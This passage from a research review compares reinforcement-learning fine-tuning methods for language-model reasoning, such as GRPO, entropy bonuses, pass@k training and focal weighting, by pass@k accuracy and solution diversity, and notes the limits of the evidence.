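On mathematics, rewarding unlikely solutions was no better than lowering the learning rate. Only the KL penalty and differential smoothing beat the untrained model's pass@256 on mathematics, and no method beat it on the other tasks. The GRPO baseline was unusually weak because it used groups of eight, which had the lowest mathematics pass@256 in the earlier comparison of group sizes. Ordinary GRPO with groups of two scored 75.0%, higher than any remedy in the table.

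Lochab and colleagues compared a different set of methods on three models. Each cell in the next table gives average pass@1, then pass@64. The entropy-based advantage method adds its bonus to the advantages instead of to the objective.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8, 74.8 | 47.4, 79.7 | 34.1, 68.4 |
| Entropy bonus | 41.6, 75.0 | 48.0, 81.7 | 31.4, 69.0 |
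| Entropy-based advantage | 40.1, 75.5 | 46.4, 83.1 | 32.1, 72.4 |
| Pass@k training | 35.1, 77.9 | 42.7, 79.9 | 28.8, 71.1 |
| Focal weighting | 39.1, 77.4 | 46.7, 81.2 | 31.8, 71.6 |
| Uniform-correct penalty | 39.7, 78.3 | 47.6, 83.3 | 33.9, 73.2 |

The uniform-correct penalty had the highest pass@64 on all three models, but it led the next-best method by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. For comparison, solving one more AIME problem raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points. Focal weighting lowered pass@1 on all three models but raised it in the experiments by Plyusov and colleagues, so its effect on accuracy seems to depend on the training setup.

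The methods differ more clearly in their diversity scores. Under GRPO, an average of 18.2% of the equations in a correct solution appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. The uniform-correct penalty raised this to 21.5%, while the other methods ranged from 15.4% to 18.7%. Focal weighting and pass@k training improved pass@64 but barely changed this kind of variety. This is consistent with the idea that changing the credit given to rare solutions affects the variety of correct answers, while other changes can improve coverage without affecting variety. However, the measure counts the same equation in different notation as different equations, so it may exaggerate the variety of solution methods.

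All these comparisons use models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the problems come from mathematics competitions. Lochab et al. and Plyusov et al. report one result for each method and model, with no measure of variation between training runs. Yu, Chen et al. report ranges, but these seem to reflect repeated evaluation rather than repeated training, since the number of runs differs between benchmarks. Cao et al. found that the gain from the same method varied more than fourfold across three seeds.

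Few of the experiments keep the other possible causes constant. A convincing test would compare redistributed credit with a control that has the same weights, step size and KL penalty but assigns the weights without regard to frequency. The random clusters of Cao and colleagues are the closest to such a control, and they produced a substantial part of the gain. Researchers could repeat that control on tasks like those in ModeBench, where a program identifies each solution exactly, and measure both pass@k and the distribution among correct solutions.
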